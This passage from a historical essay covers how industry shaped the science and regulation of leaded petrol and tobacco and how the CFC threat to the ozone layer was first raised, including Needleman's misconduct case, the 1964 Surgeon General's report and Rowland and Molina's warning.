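The hearings gave Kehoe's opponents a public platform, but the companies kept much of their influence over expert advice. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on lead in air. The academy left Patterson off the committee, made Kehoe a consultant and asked a DuPont scientist to write two important sections. When critics complained, an official replied that the academy chose people for their competence and that they did not represent their employers. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per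 cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood. The lead industry used the report in its publicity.

The EPA based its 1973 limit on a wide range of evidence, including studies of lead in roadside dust and in the blood of children who might swallow that dust, rather than on this report or Patterson's work. Bridbord and Hanson explain that Patterson's figures could not show how much a particular cut in petrol lead would help. They also feared that a court might strike down the whole rule if the industry discredited his work.

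### Needleman's study of baby teeth

In 1970 the Surgeon General called for children with "undue" lead exposure to be identified early, and the federal government began to fund substantial research on them. Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, received some of this money.

A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years. Needleman and his colleagues therefore collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, then gave a series of tests to 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead. In 1979 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the high-lead group had an average IQ of about 102, compared with about 107 in the low-lead group. The difference of about 4.5 points remained after they allowed for several family characteristics, including the parents' intelligence. Teachers also rated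 the wider group of children, and reported inattention and poor classroom behaviour more often in those with higher tooth lead.

This result was a difference in average IQ between two groups of children at the ends of the range, although Needleman and Gee describe it as a five-point fall. The researchers did not follow the same children over time, so other differences between the families might explain some of the gap.

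Critics concentrated on this possibility. Poorer families often live with more lead, and their children tend to score lower on IQ tests for other reasons. A 1981 study by Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University, found little effect of lead after allowing for the parents' IQ. Others questioned why Needleman had excluded some children and pointed out that a researcher who runs many tests will find some differences by chance.

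Official committees were cautious too. A British working party said in 1980 that it could not reach a clear conclusion on whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence, although several members later rejected that statement as too timid. In 1988 a group advising Britain's Medical Research Council thought the evidence was consistent with a small harmful effect, but that the studies could not prove it.

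### The misconduct complaint

In 1991 Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, filed a complaint with the National Institutes of Health accusing Needleman of scientific misconduct. They had examined his records while working as experts for companies that the federal government was suing over lead waste in Utah. Needleman was an expert for the government. The International Lead Zinc Research Organization, an industry body, had also paid for some of Ernhart's research. These ties gave Needleman reason to suspect the two women's motives, but did not show that the complaint was wrong or that the industry had asked for it.

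The National Institutes of Health told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman then worked, to look into the case. Much of the dispute concerned how he had selected the children and analysed the results. Newsweek's *Lead Lies and Data Tape* quotes a federal fraud investigator as saying that if the argument was about which statistical model to use, "it gets real hard to believe a misconduct charge".

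The university's first panel reported in December 1991, but the university then appointed a second one. Needleman sued, and the university responded by breaking with its usual policy and agreeing to hold the hearings in public. According to Education Week (1992), he called Ernhart's charges "absolutely untrue" and said the lead industry was attacking him, but said he would "welcome a hard look". He could have faced penalties ranging from a reprimand to an order to retract his findings. Ernhart and Scarr saw themselves as the ones taking a risk, and in 1993 they published their side of the case in *On Being a Whistleblower*.

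The university's hearing board found no scientific misconduct. In 1994 the federal Office of Research Integrity reached the same conclusion, according to a summary by a campaign group in LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water*. But the federal investigators found errors in his published accounts. Education Week's *Health Column* (1994) reported that they said he had "misrepresented his work" in several articles. The investigators did not find that the errors had influenced his conclusions, according to his obituary in the Valley News.

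Needleman later won a $250,000 prize. Its citation, Heinz Awards' *Herbert Needleman*, describes him as "exonerated", which is true of the misconduct charge but leaves out the errors. Needleman's own account, written with Gee, calls the industry's campaign against him "character assassination" and also leaves out the errors. The inquiries showed that his critics had found real faults, but did not show that he had been dishonest.

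By then other researchers had tested his main claim. A New Zealand study that followed children as they grew up also measured lead in their teeth, and in 1988 it linked higher levels to worse results on every measure of school performance, according to the chronology in Wilson and Horrocks. In 2005 an international team combined data from seven groups of children, including one Ernhart had studied in Cleveland. As blood lead rose from less than 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by about six points. A decilitre of blood weighs a little over 100 grams, so this harm appeared at about an eighth of Kehoe's threshold.

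### How much five points matter

A loss of five points in every child, the hypothetical case described earlier, would roughly double the share scoring below 70, from about 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, because 70 would then be 1.67 standard deviations below the average instead of 2. The lead industry dismissed a five-point difference as small. It may be small for one child, whose score can vary by several points from one test to the next.

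In a population of one million children, the number scoring below 70 would rise from about 23,000 to about 48,000, and the number scoring above 130 would fall from about 23,000 to about 10,000.

The calculation assumes that all children lose the same amount. If half lost ten points and the other half lost none, the average would still fall by five, but about 5.7 per cent would score below 70. An uneven loss is more realistic, because children who live beside busy roads or in houses with old lead paint take in more lead.

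### National blood surveys

Even if lead lowered IQ, the companies could still argue that petrol was not the main source of exposure. Many doctors thought the real problem was old paint, which had caused the worst childhood poisonings, and some feared that a campaign against petrol would take money and attention away from paint.

The best evidence came from a national health survey that included blood lead at the request of Kathryn Mahaffey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by about 50 per cent and average blood lead by 37 per cent. Old paint was still on the walls, so it was unlikely to explain such a quick drop. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans then, which probably accounts for some of the fall. But researchers later found the same close link between petrol lead and blood lead in studies on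 six continents. In northern Italy, scientists used lead isotopes, atoms of lead with different weights, to show that petrol was a substantial source of people's exposure.

The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 3.2 in 1991. This fall also gave researchers what Kehoe's comparisons had lacked, enough people with low exposure. In the late 1970s more than three-quarters of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms per decilitre. Bridbord and Hanson note that scientists could not have identified the effects of lower doses until the phase-out had begun. As the evidence improved, American health officials lowered the level they considered too high for a child from 60 micrograms in the 1960s to 10 in the early 1990s.

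### The catalytic converter

Lead was removed from petrol partly because of health research and partly because it damaged catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in exhaust gases, and carmakers planned to achieve them with converters, which use platinum to turn the gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had helped introduce leaded petrol but had sold its share of the Ethyl corporation in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit converters and that lead would have to be removed from petrol.

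The EPA made two rules. One required filling stations to sell lead-free petrol for new cars, mainly to protect the cars' catalytic converters. The other, from December 1973, reduced the total amount of lead in petrol to protect health. It aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent between 1971 and 1980, and it survived a challenge in court.

Opponents argued that the health rule was unnecessary because leaded petrol would disappear anyway as drivers replaced their old cars. EPA officials answered that this would take many years, and that someone might invent a converter that worked with lead. They also thought a health-based rule would encourage action in countries that did not require converters.

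Both rules were in force in the late 1970s, so the fall in petrol lead does not show how much each contributed. The comparison is clearer in Germany, which cut the limit from the usual 0.6 grams of lead per litre to 0.4 in 1972 and to 0.15 in 1976, on scientific advice about health and without converters. It introduced lead-free petrol only in 1984, when it wanted converters to reduce the air pollution that was damaging its forests. Britain had an energetic public campaign about children's health, and in 1983 its government agreed to seek lead-free petrol across Europe. Germany then supported the British proposal for the sake of its forests. Nigel Haigh, who describes the negotiations in Needleman and Gee's chapter, thinks it quite possible that Europe would not have agreed if either concern had been missing.

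Health evidence was therefore enough to bring large reductions, while the converter did more to make lead-free petrol widely available. In the United States, Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, used the blood surveys in the 1980s to defend the limit against officials who wanted fewer regulations. The agency then based its complete removal of lead from petrol on his analyses.

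## Organised doubt and official expert reviews: tobacco

The makers of leaded petrol could put off hard questions for forty years because they paid for nearly all the research. Cigarette makers never had that advantage. Universities, a cancer charity and Britain's Medical Research Council supported the main studies of smoking, and leading journals published them from 1950. The companies could not hide the findings, so they tried to persuade people that the findings proved nothing.

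### Critics before 1950

The first campaigns against cigarettes were largely about character. In Britain, worries about boys' health were mixed with fears of delinquency and hooliganism, according to *Superman vs. Nick O'Teen*. Parliament restricted sales to children in 1908. In the United States, the temperance campaigner Lucy Page Gaston led an Anti-Cigarette League, which helped win bans in several states. The last of these states repealed its ban in 1927.

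Later critics were still linked with prohibition, though they had nothing to do with it. In 1991 the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds called Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, a "back door prohibitionist". *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) shows from the tobacco companies' own files that R. J. Reynolds's publicity firm had found this message worked best with the public.

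The early medical critics of tobacco were mostly neglected. Fritz Lickint, who had warned about lung cancer in 1929, found an audience in Nazi Germany, where the regime disliked smoking. An official anti-drugs committee backed his enormous 1939 book on tobacco. That year Franz Müller, a Cologne doctor, compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men. Only 3 of the patients had never smoked, compared with 14 of the healthy men. German scientists noticed this study and a larger one from 1943, but English-language journals seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

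In 1938 the American biometrician Raymond Pearl reported on survival, rather than cancer, among nearly 7,000 men. Of those alive at 30, about two-thirds of the non-smokers reached 60, but fewer than half of the heavy smokers did. American newspapers gave his findings little space, and the press critic George Seldes blamed the papers' income from cigarette advertising.

In Britain, Lennox Johnston gave nicotine injections to 35 volunteers, including himself, and found that they craved the drug when the injections stopped. He reported this in the *Lancet*, a leading journal, in 1942 and went on to call for a total ban on smoking, according to *Estimates of global research productivity in using nicotine replacement therapy*. Officials took up the question only five years later, prompted by the death figures.

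Annual lung cancer deaths in England and Wales had already risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and better diagnosis explained only part of the rise. The famous studies of 1950 therefore came before the danger was recognised but after the harm had begun. Lickint and Pearl had a better claim to have given an early warning, though smokers were already dying in large numbers when they wrote.

### The studies of 1950

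Berridge (2007) recounts in *Medicine and the Public* that the Medical Research Council held an informal conference on lung cancer in February 1947 and agreed to pay for a large statistical study. Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, and Richard Doll, a physician, ran the study from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Doll half expected the cause to be cars or tarred roads.

They ran a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients of the same sex and about the same age who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group.

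Such results are usually expressed as an odds ratio. The men with lung cancer included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, while the others included 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers. Dividing 647/2 by 622/27 gives an odds ratio of about 14. When a disease is rare, this number approximates how many times more likely smokers are to get it than non-smokers. Here it depends heavily on the two non-smokers with lung cancer, so the true figure could have been much lower or higher. But the men with lung cancer had also smoked more heavily, with about 26 per cent smoking at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others.

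A few months earlier Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St Louis, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar study of 684 patients in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 96.5 per cent had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7 per cent of male hospital patients without cancer.

Sceptics had two good objections. Seriously ill people may search their memories for a cause, and an interviewer who knows the diagnosis may press them harder. Doll and Hill had a partial answer, because some patients first diagnosed with lung cancer turned out to have something else. These patients and their interviewers had believed the diagnosis, yet the patients' smoking habits looked like those of the comparison group.

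The other objection was that the comparison group was made up of hospital patients, who are not typical of the public. Some of them were ill from diseases that smoking also causes, which would make the difference look smaller than it was, much as Kehoe's "unexposed" men had hidden the effect of lead. But nobody could be sure from hospital interviews alone which way the error went.

### Following people who were still well

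In a cohort study, researchers instead record the habits of healthy people first, then wait to see who dies and of what. Because people report their habits before any diagnosis, the diagnosis cannot bias their memory. Smokers and non-smokers come from the same group, so there is no risk of choosing a poor separate comparison group. The researchers can also measure death rates directly, for every cause of death.

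In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to all British doctors, and about 40,000 sent usable replies. Doctors were convenient because the medical register made them easy to trace. By 1954 lung cancer had killed 36 of the men aged 35 or over, all of them smokers. The second report, in 1956, gave yearly lung cancer death rates of 0.07 per thousand in non-smokers and 1.66 in the heaviest smokers, about 24 times as high. The rate rose with each increase in the amount smoked.

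The American Cancer Society's study was much larger. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn used volunteers to enrol 187,783 men aged 50 to 69 and followed them for 44 months, during which 11,870 died. Men who had smoked cigarettes regularly had a death rate 68 per cent higher than men who had never smoked, and were roughly ten times as likely to die of lung cancer. About half of the extra deaths were from coronary heart disease.

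Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, found this last result suspicious. He argued that smoking seemed to be linked to too many diseases, which might mean that smokers were a different sort of person or that unusually healthy non-smokers had joined the study. If healthy volunteers explained the result, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk over the years, but it did not. A cohort study could not, however, rule out the possibility that smokers were different from birth.

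### How the companies made doubt

At the end of 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had given 44 per cent of them cancer. Newspapers and magazines covered the story. In mid-December the heads of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired Hill and Knowlton, a publicity firm. Its founder, John W. Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

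The first result of this advice was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. The companies said that the mouse experiments were inconclusive, that experts disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and that there was no proof that cigarettes were among the causes. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research and to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

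The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was meant to keep that last promise. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. The committee gave grants to real scientists, and much of their work was sound. But a large part of the money went to research on heredity, viruses, air pollution and the basic biology of cancer, and little went to testing directly whether cigarettes were to blame. Each study of another possible cause, however honest, gave the companies another reason to say the matter was complicated.

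The tobacco industry also spread doubt through a newsletter for doctors and researchers. The epidemiologist David Michaels said it ran the headline "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). He also quoted the industry's best-known internal memo, which the tobacco company Brown & Williamson produced in 1969: "Doubt is our product". The memo's author added that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in people's minds.

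This approach took advantage of the burden of proof, since the companies did not need to show that cigarettes were safe and mostly did not try. LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber (2024) explain in *Clearing the Air* that the companies measured the evidence against Koch's postulates, nineteenth-century rules for proving that a microbe causes an infection. One rule is that the microbe must be present in every case. Some people who have never smoked get lung cancer, so no number of deaths among smokers could satisfy this rule.

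The effect of this doubt is hard to measure, because smokers had their own reasons to want to believe it. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 44 per cent of Americans said that smoking caused cancer. In a 1962 poll, 38 per cent said that it caused lung cancer. The questions may have differed, but four more years of evidence had plainly not convinced the public.

### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's reply

The most distinguished sceptic was R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and of genetics. In 1957 and 1958 he argued that a gene might make some people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. Smokers would then get lung cancer more often even if cigarettes were harmless. No one could assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so no experiment could rule this out.

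Fisher had some evidence for half of his theory, which suggested that genes influence who smokes. In a German study of twins, 33 of 51 identical pairs had the same smoking habits, compared with 11 of 31 non-identical pairs. He also pointed to an oddity in Doll and Hill's first study, in which the lung cancer patients said they inhaled slightly less often than the other patients. Fisher was a pipe smoker and a paid adviser to the British tobacco manufacturers, but neither fact makes his argument wrong, and it deserved a proper answer.

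Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, published one with five colleagues in 1959. They asked how common such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that the gene multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by *r*. Let *p*₁ be the proportion of smokers who carry it and *p*₀ the proportion of non-smokers. The risk in smokers divided by the risk in non-smokers is then

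(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)).

If the gene is more common in smokers, this number is always smaller than *p*₁/*p*₀, however dangerous the gene is. If half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carried a gene that raised the risk twentyfold, smokers would get lung cancer only about 3.6 times as often as non-smokers. With the same carrier rates, even a much more dangerous gene could not raise the figure above 5.

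The studies had found a ratio of about 9. The gene could explain this only if it were at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. That would be impossible if more than one non-smoker in nine carried it, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would then need to have it. The twins showed a far weaker link between genes and smoking. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the paper's summary: "no such agent has been found or suggested".

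Cornfield's argument shows how strong the hidden cause must be, and a sceptic would still have to find it. The argument does not prove that smoking causes cancer. A gene also fits badly with the other facts. Among British men over 45, lung cancer became six times as common between 1930 and 1945, according to Berridge, and a population's genes do not change that fast. People who gave up smoking had lower death rates than those who carried on, so Fisher's gene would also have had to cause the carriers who were less vulnerable to quit.

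Fisher died in 1962 without changing his mind. LeMaistre and colleagues write that the companies went on using his theory and Berkson's doubts to suggest that scientists were still divided.

### The Royal College of Physicians, 1962

By 1957 the Medical Research Council and the US Surgeon General had both said publicly that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Few people seem to have changed their habits as a result, so those who wanted action looked for a more influential body.

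In November 1956, a member of the Royal College of Physicians, the senior body of British hospital doctors, proposed that it issue a statement on smoking. The president, Lord Brain, replied that every doctor must already know Doll and Hill's work and that advising the public was probably not the College's job. His successor, Robert Platt, disagreed. George Godber, the government's deputy chief medical officer, was frustrated by his own ministry's inaction and quietly helped to set up a committee in 1959.

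The committee met nine times. It dropped air pollution from the report, partly because people could avoid cigarettes but not dirty air, and partly because it did not want to distract from the evidence on smoking. It took statistics from the tobacco manufacturers and let them see the report informally before publication. A vice-president of Hill and Knowlton later boasted that "English associates" had warned the firm what was coming, so the American industry's spokesman had a denunciation ready.

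*Smoking and Health* appeared in March 1962, and the College held its first press conference to launch it. When a reporter remarked that the risk for heavy smokers was only one in 23, Platt asked him whether he would fly with an airline if one in 23 of its planes crashed. The College had wanted to print 5,000 copies, but the committee's secretary insisted on 10,000, which sold out within days.

The government accepted the science but did little about it. The Treasury opposed higher taxes on the more harmful products. Lord Hailsham, the minister in charge, told the manufacturers that the government did not want to "induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits". The government chose health education and voluntary limits on advertising. A ban on television cigarette advertisements followed in 1965, and warnings on packets in 1971.

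### The Surgeon General's committee, 1962 to 1964

In June 1961 four American health charities and associations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking. The White House turned them down. Luther Terry, the new Surgeon General, sent his department two proposals of his own in early 1962 and got no answer. On 23 May a reporter asked Kennedy at a televised press conference whether he agreed that smoking caused disease. Kennedy said the subject was sensitive and the stock market was already in enough difficulty, and he promised a fuller reply. Two weeks later Terry had permission to appoint a committee.

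Terry let the tobacco industry help choose the committee. Government agencies, medical bodies and the industry's two main organisations drew up a list of about 150 scientists, and each could strike out a name "for whatever reason". Anyone who had taken a public position on smoking was ineligible. Peter Hamill, the doctor who ran the selection, said the industry's representatives struck out nobody. Two of the ten members chosen came from the industry's suggestions. Half of the committee smoked, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*.

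David Rutstein of Harvard called this a "popularity contest". After ten years of argument almost every expert had a view, so the rule shut out the people who knew the evidence best. The rule also forced out Herman Kraybill, whom Terry had named as executive director, before the committee first met. Kraybill had told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests that tobacco is a health hazard", and Hill and Knowlton had circulated the interview to its tobacco clients. Nobody replaced him, so Hamill did both jobs for nine months, until exhaustion and three ruptured discs in his neck put him on medical leave.

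The arrangement made it hard for the industry to call any finding against cigarettes biased, because the industry had approved the committee.

LeMaistre was the youngest member of the committee, and Shopland began by photocopying articles for its staff, so they wrote their history as insiders. They also describe pressure from within the government. In May 1963 Terry's deputy told the members to finish sooner than agreed. The members threatened to resign together and explain why at a press conference, and they kept the agreed timetable.

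Later that month some committee members met in Toronto to question Oscar Auerbach, a pathologist who had examined the airways of smokers and non-smokers under the microscope. He had found thick layers of abnormal cells in smokers, more of them in heavier smokers, and none in people who had never smoked. His findings showed the committee physical changes through which smoking could lead to tumours, which the statistics alone could not show.

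The members still needed a standard of proof to replace Koch's postulates. In June, Hamill took a few epidemiologists to Saratoga Springs, New York, for three days to work one out. At the last dinner Reuel Stallones emptied a packet of Lucky Strikes and wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper, and the others added a fifth:

- **Consistency:** different investigators, working at different times and places, find the same association.
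- **Strength:** the disease is many times more common in exposed people.
- **Specificity:** the exposure goes with this disease in particular.
- **Time:** the exposure comes before the disease.
- **Coherence:** the association fits what else scientists know, such as the growth of smoking and the changes in smokers' lungs.

No single criterion was decisive, and specificity was the weakest, because smokers also had more bronchitis and heart disease. But the list let reviewers combine several kinds of imperfect evidence to reach a judgement.

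The evidence on lung cancer was strong. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies, although single studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. The seven cohort studies were more consistent. Smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers on average, and at least 4.9 times as often in every study. The committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among its heavily smoking workers. Those studies compared employees with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and had no record of which employees smoked.

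Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, when the stock market was closed. The committee had concluded unanimously that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. It was more cautious about women, whom researchers had studied less, and about coronary disease. It also decided that smoking was a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement that later surgeons general reversed.

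The lead committee of 1926 reached its reassuring conclusion in about seven months, after examining 252 men. Terry's committee examined no one itself, but had 13 months to review more than 7,000 publications, including cohort studies covering more than a million men in total. Most of the important research was independent of the industry. Industry influence did less damage when companies helped choose the committee members than when they supplied the evidence.

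### After the verdict

Americans bought 15 per cent fewer cigarettes in the three months after the report, but only 5 per cent fewer over the whole year. By 1968, 78 per cent believed that smoking caused cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

The committee had called for "appropriate remedial action" without saying what it should be. A second committee was supposed to decide that, but Terry's department never appointed it. President Johnson needed votes from the tobacco states for his civil rights bill. When the Federal Trade Commission tried to require a blunt warning on packets and in advertisements, Congress overrode it in 1965 by requiring a milder warning on packets only.

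The industry's allies in Congress also punished the agencies responsible. The small federal office that compiled later reports on smoking moved through five parent agencies in its first seven years, as each agency's whole budget came under scrutiny. In 1974 the office's staff fell from 43 to 5, but it kept publishing. Cigarette consumption per adult never returned to its 1963 level, and by 2022 it had fallen to 759 cigarettes a year.

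### Later critics

Doll received a knighthood and many scientific prizes. Some people who later challenged the companies, either from inside them or on unsettled questions, had a harder time.

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, in 1980 to study how nicotine affects the brain. He and a colleague, Paul Mele, found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can cause dependence. A journal accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it and closed their laboratory in 1984. A confidentiality agreement kept DeNoble quiet until 1994, when Congress pressed the company into releasing him from it and he testified.

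Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. Two years later he told the television programme *60 Minutes* and a court in Mississippi that his former employer knew nicotine was addictive and that its lawyers had altered scientific records. He too had signed a confidentiality agreement, which whistleblower law did not clearly override. Brown & Williamson sued him, and its investigators compiled a 500-page file on his private life. The *Wall Street Journal* checked the file and found many of the serious charges unsupported. The broadcaster, CBS, feared a lawsuit and held back most of the interview for three months. By then Wigand was teaching in a secondary school for about a tenth of his old salary. The company dropped its suit in 1997 as part of a wider settlement with the states.

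Brown & Williamson's reason for dismissing Wigand is disputed, and he had not yet spoken publicly at the time, but the lawsuit and the file were clearly retaliation.

Glantz was an outsider with a university post. In 1990 he and William Parmley, a cardiologist, estimated that other people's smoke killed 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. The journal that published their work also printed three letters criticising it. The tobacco industry had arranged all three, but only one disclosed this. The letters may have made fair points, but readers of the other two could not tell who was paying for them.

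The pressure grew in 1994, when the National Cancer Institute gave Glantz almost $600,000 for research that partly covered tobacco companies' donations to politicians. A Philip Morris plan headed "Action Plan: Scientists", which named only him, proposed having third parties place embarrassing advertisements, writing to researchers' deans and approaching friendly members of Congress. Within months a little-known group with links to the company ran a newspaper advertisement against him. In 1995 a House committee objected to the grant in its report on the institute's budget. The institute then stopped paying for the work on political donations, but moved the money to other parts of his project, and the American Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to finish it.

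In 1997 a new organisation called Californians for Scientific Integrity sued the University of California over a study in which Glantz had found that smoking bans did not hurt restaurants' takings. A smokers' group financed by Philip Morris had recruited the organisation's members, promising that they would not have to attend meetings or pay anything. Glantz and his co-author published minor corrections that did not change the study's conclusions. A judge dismissed the case after less than five months and the appeals failed, but university staff lost a good deal of time to depositions and court papers.

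Glantz co-wrote the fullest account of these events, and he and Landman acknowledge that this could lead to accusations of bias, but they rely on about 500 industry documents. In 1995 a Philip Morris representative told *USA Today* that the company had no part in "this Glantz effort". The action plan became public later, after lawsuits forced the companies to open their files.

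## A prediction tested by measurement: CFCs and the ozone layer

Two chemists warned about CFCs when there were no known victims and no sign yet that anything had gone wrong, whereas the doctors who investigated smoking started from patients who were already dying.

In January 1972 Sherwood Rowland heard a lecture in Florida about James Lovelock's discovery of a CFC in the air of both hemispheres. Few people thought it mattered. Thomas Midgley's team, which had recently worked on leaded petrol, had chosen CFCs because they were so unreactive, and Lovelock wrote in 1973 that the traces in the air posed no conceivable hazard. Rowland wanted to know what eventually happened to the CFCs. In 1973 he offered the problem, along with several others, to Mario Molina, a new postdoctoral researcher, who chose it immediately. The US Atomic Energy Commission had paid for Rowland's research since 1956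 and let him pursue the question, so the makers of CFCs had no say in the work.

### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Rowland and Molina (2001) explained in their joint lecture, *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, that most gases leave the lower atmosphere in one of three ways. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidising chemicals in the air attack many of the others. CFCs are colourless, barely dissolve in water and resist oxidation, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up. About halfway up the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. The two chemists calculated that this would take about 50 years on average for one of the two main CFCs and 100 years for the other.

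The chlorine atom then reacts with ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses that atom to a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine. Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Because the chlorine is a catalyst and is not used up, a single CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A few parts per billion of chlorine could therefore reduce ozone present in parts per million.

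Chemists in London had already measured how fast both reactions go, so Rowland and Molina could calculate the effect. By December 1973 they had found no error. When Rowland's wife asked how the work was going, he answered, "Good, but it might be the end of the world," according to *F. Sherwood Rowland*, a memoir by three fellow scientists (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022). Two other Americans, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had discovered the same chlorine cycle some months earlier while studying exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle, but they had not connected the cycle with CFCs.

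Because CFCs last so long, the damage would lag far behind the sales. If factories release a constant amount *E* every year and the gas survives for *τ* years on average, the amount in the air after *t* years is

*Eτ*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)).

After 30 years of steady emissions, a gas that lasts 100 years in the air has built up to only 26 per cent of the level it would eventually reach. If emissions then stop, 61 per cent of the gas is still there 50 years later. Waiting for a clear loss of ozone before acting would therefore mean living with that loss for generations.

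According to Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, scientists then predicted that the ozone layer outside the polar regions would lose 5 to 15 per cent of its ozone by 2050 if CFC emissions grew to tens of times their 1970s level. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which would cause more skin cancers and cataracts and damage crops. But ozone also varies naturally with the season, the weather and the solar cycle, and in 1974 any loss was too small to distinguish from that variation.

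### How people received the warning

Rowland (1987) recalled that the paper passed "almost unnoticed" when it appeared in *Nature* in June 1974. He and Molina took five copies of a 150-page technical version to the American Chemical Society's meeting in September. After the society held a press conference, they had to hand out about 250 more within weeks.

CFC manufacturers reacted sharply. They sold about $2 billion worth of the chemicals a year and estimated that $200 billion of business depended on them. In 1974 an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, promised Congress that the company would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The next year DuPont bought a full-page advertisement that made an ordinary argument about the burden of proof. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the environmental campaign group EIA, quotes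 the advertisement: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." EIA adds that a senior DuPont official called the ozone science "pure science fiction".

An article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* was a smear. It accused the two chemists of being Soviet agents out to destroy capitalism, according to a *New York Times* obituary of Rowland quoted by the campaign group EDF. But EIA writes that the article implied this, and UCI, Rowland's own university, writes that the magazine speculated about Rowland alone.

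Some scientists also thought the pair had gone too far by asking for a ban. Lovelock called for a "bit of British caution" in response to their "missionary" zeal (Brooks, 2012, *Sherwood Rowland*). This was a scientific disagreement, and his view was reasonable in 1974 because nobody had yet found the chlorine in the stratosphere.

The best-known story about Rowland's punishment is that chemistry departments stopped inviting him to speak for about a decade. In the days after his death in March 2012, EDF wrote that he had "reportedly" received no such invitations, and Brooks wrote that "almost no" departments had asked him and that industry groups had ignored him for twelve years. Ten years later, Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues wrote in a memoir that seminar invitations "dried up for almost a decade" and that few students applied to work with him. None of these accounts mentions a specific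 department, cancelled lecture or document. The memoir deserves the most weight because its co-author Donald Blake joined Rowland's group as a doctoral student in 1978 and could see some of this for himself. The story is therefore a believable recollection by people close to Rowland, but nobody seems to have counted the invitations.

Even if that account is accurate, other people were listening to Rowland. In October 1974 the National Academy of Sciences, which had left Patterson off its committee on lead, put Rowland on a five-member panel to judge how urgent the problem was. A House subcommittee held hearings in December. By the following year a committee from 14 federal agencies had reviewed the argument, and the academy had begun a full study funded by five of those agencies. According to UCI, scientists doing similar research stood by him. The academy elected him a member in 1978.

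### Why the United States acted on spray cans

The committee of federal agencies concluded in 1975 that regulation of CFCs would probably be necessary unless the academy found something wrong with the science. The burden of proof had shifted since 1926, when the committee on lead let sales continue because it had found no good grounds for a ban.

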